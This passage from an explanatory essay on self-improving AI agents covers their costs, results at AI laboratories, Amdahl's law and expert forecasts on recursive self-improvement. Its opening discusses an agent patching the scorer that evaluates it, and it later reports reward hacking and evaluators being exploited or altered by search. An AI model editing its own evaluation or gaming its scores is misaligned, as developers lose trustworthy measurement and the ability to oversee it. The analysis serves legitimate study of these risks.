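The final agent also repaired a faulty scorer. On one task, the scoring program crashed on every test case if a solution failed one. The agent added a small patch so that the other cases still counted. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent fixed the evaluation instead of exploiting it.

However, the repair also fit the agent's incentives, because a solution that fails one case scores higher if the other cases still count. The repair doesn't show what the agent would do if an honest repair lowered its score. Because the agent's code could affect how the scorer behaved, the same access could allow a harmful change, so the developers would still need to review each patch or block the agent's access to the scorer.

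The two cases suggest that hidden tests are safer than detectors the agent can edit. They can't show which system is more prone to reward hacking, because one is a single incident in which an agent altered the evidence used to score it, and the other is a measured rate on tasks whose final scores the agents couldn't see.

### Which failures blind search shares

In the examples of premature convergence and low mutation rates, the mutations were blind, and the failures occurred because the search adjusted its own settings. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require informed proposals. A blind search with a fixed mutation rate avoids it, but the fixed rate may be wrong from the start. Selection can also discard a version that would have led to something better. A search that only compares scores can't have exploding meta-gradients, because it doesn't calculate meta-gradients.

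Luck affects every search that keeps its highest scorers, especially blind search, which usually tests more candidates. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 equally good candidates would look more than 22 points better than it is, compared with 17 points for the best of 80. But a false acceptance does less harm when the improver is fixed. A falsely accepted planner is a worse starting point, but the code that makes the next changes still works as well as before. In a self-modifying system, the falsely accepted change may be to that code.

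Blind search can also improve the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao cite earlier work in which evolutionary algorithms exploited their evaluators. A blind search finds an exploit only if a mutation happens to produce it, whereas a language model that can read the scoring code may find it in a few attempts. A blind search can alter the detector only if the detector is part of what it mutates.

Keeping old versions lets developers undo a bad change, but Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't recover the resources already used. If a system accepts a faulty improver at step 20 and its developers notice at step 60, they can restore the version from step 19. However, the 40 steps in between still used up tests, and the working improver might have found other changes in that time.

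## Costs and results in working AI laboratories

Zhang and colleagues estimate that their two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000 in language-model fees, and that the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. The self-modifying system cost about $730 for each percentage point it gained, and the fixed improver about $530. The 11 extra points that seem to come from self-modification cost nearly $1,100 each.

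Much of the money went to testing. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing each of the 41 agents that could still edit code on 50 tasks would cost about $12,000, more than half the total. The fixed improver produced only 26 such agents, which would cost about $7,600 to test. The full system cost more partly because more of its agents worked well enough to test.

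The same number of tasks on Polyglot cost about $5, partly because the agents ran on a cheaper model. The choice of benchmark and model can therefore affect the cost much more than the choice of improver. Zhang and colleagues defend the expense by noting that the best commercial coding agents take much skilled labor to build. That is a fair point, though their system also needed researchers to design it.

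In AIDE², testing a rewritten research agent likewise cost more than proposing it. Srikanth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to write the proposals and a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, in the agents being tested.

Time and money also explain why Srikanth and colleagues couldn't settle whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements. At the pace of the eight-day main run, one 50-step run takes about four days. Halving the statistical error of their ignition test would require 18 more runs, which would take about 72 days if done one after another. They would also want to test the final agent from each run on outside benchmarks. At the spending limits they used, two of those benchmarks could cost up to $830 per agent, or about $20,000 for all 24 runs.

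### Maintaining an agent that rewrote itself

A successful run leaves its developers with code they didn't write. Srikanth and colleagues describe their evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they don't know which parts improve performance and which are unused leftovers from earlier steps. The rule for penalizing lucky scores may be a leftover, since it never changed a decision in the runs they replayed.

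One way to find out which changes helped is to remove some and test the agent again. With seven accepted changes, removing them one at a time takes seven tests. But two changes may help only in combination, and there are 128 combinations of seven changes. Later changes may also depend on earlier ones, so some combinations may not run.

An evolved agent also has to fit into an existing product, which may require features that the benchmark never tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex for people to oversee. Their archive records which agent each version came from, so developers can trace a change to its origin, but they still have to work out what the change does.

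Changes to a harness can become less useful when a team adopts a new language model. On ALE-Bench, Srikanth and colleagues gave several models a budget of $20 per run each. Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness scored 1,858, higher than the more expensive Fable 5 with the original harness, which scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's score. A team that switches models may therefore need to recheck whether its accumulated changes are worth keeping.

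### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

Changes to ordinary software can be easier to maintain. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The system produced a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the rule as simple code that people can read and debug, and lists this as an advantage in daily operation.

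AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of the models it runs on. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made that part of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind says this work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that Google now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Changes to Google's Spanner database reduced the extra data written during storage by 20 percent. The update also reports that, among customers, FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4 percent over already heavily optimized solutions, and Klarna doubled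 the training speed of one of its largest models.

Google or its customers measured all of these gains. The gains are good evidence that informed proposals can improve real systems, but they provide little evidence about self-modification. Faster training saves computation, but it doesn't by itself make Gemini better at proposing programs. These projects also didn't change the rest of AlphaEvolve, including the code that chooses which earlier programs to build on.

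The results also lack a blind-variation control. For the matrix multiplication, such a control could have tested the same number of randomly chosen ways to divide the work. It might have found much of the 23 percent, or little of it. The other observations from working laboratories also lack such a control, so none of them can show how much faster informed or self-modifying systems are than blind search.

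### Why a faster part may not make a faster whole

The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent would make sense if the multiplication took only about a twentieth of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had eliminated that step, training would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

The general rule is known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

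overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

When 40 percent of the work becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.6 + 0.04, or 64 percent of what it was, which is an overall speed-up of about 1.6. If that 40 percent took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67.

Speeding up one task can also make another take longer. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week, 16 of them writing code, and an AI system makes the writing ten times faster. The developer may then need more time for review, because they didn't write the code themselves.

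| Part of the work | Before | Writing ten times faster | Same, but review takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Reviewing code | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Everything else | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 25.6 hours | 29.6 hours |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.56 | 1.35 |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model, Claude, produced more code, and Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain this.

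The law applies to a fixed mix of work. When code becomes easier to produce, people may write tools or run experiments that they would once have skipped. A team could then achieve more than the formula predicts, but the extra projects are probably less valuable on average than the ones it would have done anyway.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Their evidence is more relevant, but they choose what to measure and publish, and outsiders usually can't check it.

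In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tries to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement on a fixed task, but the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Google's 23 percent speed-up came from code already used to train a major model, which probably had less room for improvement.

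Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. By its count, the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate work done by a similar model, though this bias would have to change over time to explain such a large rise.

Despite these gains, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its overall development speed. The figures are compatible because, by Amdahl's law, even a 52-fold speed-up must apply to about 51 percent of the work to make the whole twice as fast. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, development would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but the index doesn't measure that.

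Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That share is even harder to convert into a gain in speed. If researchers had spent a quarter of their time writing code, automating all of that work would make them at most 1.33 times as fast.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

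Commenting on *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's post about this work, Willison (2026) says that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents rose sharply in 2026, as it did almost everywhere else. Heavy use suggests that the researchers find the agents helpful, but it doesn't show how much sooner they finish a project or whether the agents have become better at improving agents.

### Research with and without a clear score

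AI agents do best on research problems where a computer can grade the result. Anthropic reports one such case on its Alignment Science Blog, where the problem was how to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, a score of 0.5 means the strong model gets 70 percent.

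Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine automated researchers then reached 0.97 in five days. Together they used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. If the two people each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The score was measured on data held back for the test, which makes the result more convincing. But the people were tuning known methods to provide a baseline, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have achieved with 800 hours and freedom to try anything. It also covers only one problem, chosen because it has a clear score.

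In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

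R&D World reports that the study's researchers disagreed about the cause. They considered a lack of creativity, poor judgment and a tendency to stick with an early idea. Better engineering wouldn't necessarily solve any of these problems.

Several features of the study may have counted against the agents. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Members of the core team had also said publicly that they don't expect recursive self-improvement soon. But reviewers who know a question that well are likely to notice mistakes that others would miss.

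The larger limitation is the small number of cases, since an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail twice in a row 25 percent of the time. The researchers also couldn't test Fable 5 fully, because Anthropic limits what it will do on advanced AI research. The study is a useful warning against inferring research ability from coding ability, but it can't show how often current agents would fail.

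### When improvement would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating. Srikanth and colleagues observe that research tends to become harder as a field advances. For progress to accelerate, each improvement has to increase the speed of research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one.

Suppose the first improvement takes 10 weeks, and each one after that takes 20 percent more work than the last. If every improvement makes research faster by a fraction *g*, the time for the tenth is

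10 × [1.2/(1 + *g*)]⁹ weeks.

| Speed gained from each improvement | Time for the first | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 10 percent | 10 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 20 percent | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 30 percent | 10 weeks | 4.9 weeks |

In the second row, feedback more than halves the time for the tenth improvement, but progress still slows. Progress accelerates only in the last row. A company could therefore report large, real savings from AI while remaining well below the threshold.

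Amdahl's law makes the threshold harder to reach, because *g* refers to the speed of the whole research process. A 1 percent cut in training time adds at most about 1 percent to that speed. Nobody has reliable values for *g* or the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarizes three possible futures that Anthropic has outlined. Progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient while people choose the research direction, or AI could take over the whole process of improving itself. Anthropic says it is in the second scenario and considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of the trends flattening.

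That is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the standard equation for growth toward a limit, a quantity that has reached 10 percent of its limit is still growing at 90 percent of its original rate, a slowdown that would be almost invisible in noisy measurements.

Zitong Yang doubts that the process can yet run without people. He does not oppose automating research, and his Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), includes work on using AI to search for better learning algorithms. In an interview for Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), an article in *Der Spiegel*, he gives two reasons for his doubts.

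People still decide what the AI should improve. Current models can't divide a goal as broad as building a superintelligence into a sensible series of projects. They also aren't good enough at judging their own results. Yang considers this the more serious gap, because a system that can't tell a good change from a bad one may get stuck after the first round. His example is Anthropic's developers, who have to check Claude's code line by line because too much of it doesn't work.

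The experiments with self-editing agents mostly avoid both problems because people supply the benchmark used to judge the results, so their success doesn't answer Yang's objection. AIDE² comes somewhat closer because its agents did well on tasks that weren't used in the search, but people chose those tasks too.

Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, is more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions already exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He compares self-improving AI today to image generation about ten years ago, which produced poor pictures then but soon produced realistic ones. This comparison does not establish that self-improving AI will improve as quickly.

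Clune puts the probability of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. He has a financial interest in the outcome, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such systems. But his two-year forecast is fairly cautious and is compatible with Yang's view.

Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects models to overcome the present barriers, but he thinks the decisive step will come when AI can act in the physical world. Robots that can operate any tool or machine could build more robots, improving their own hardware. A laboratory with better software still has to wait for new chips and data centers, and such robots would remove that limit. However, progress would then depend on slow physical trials.
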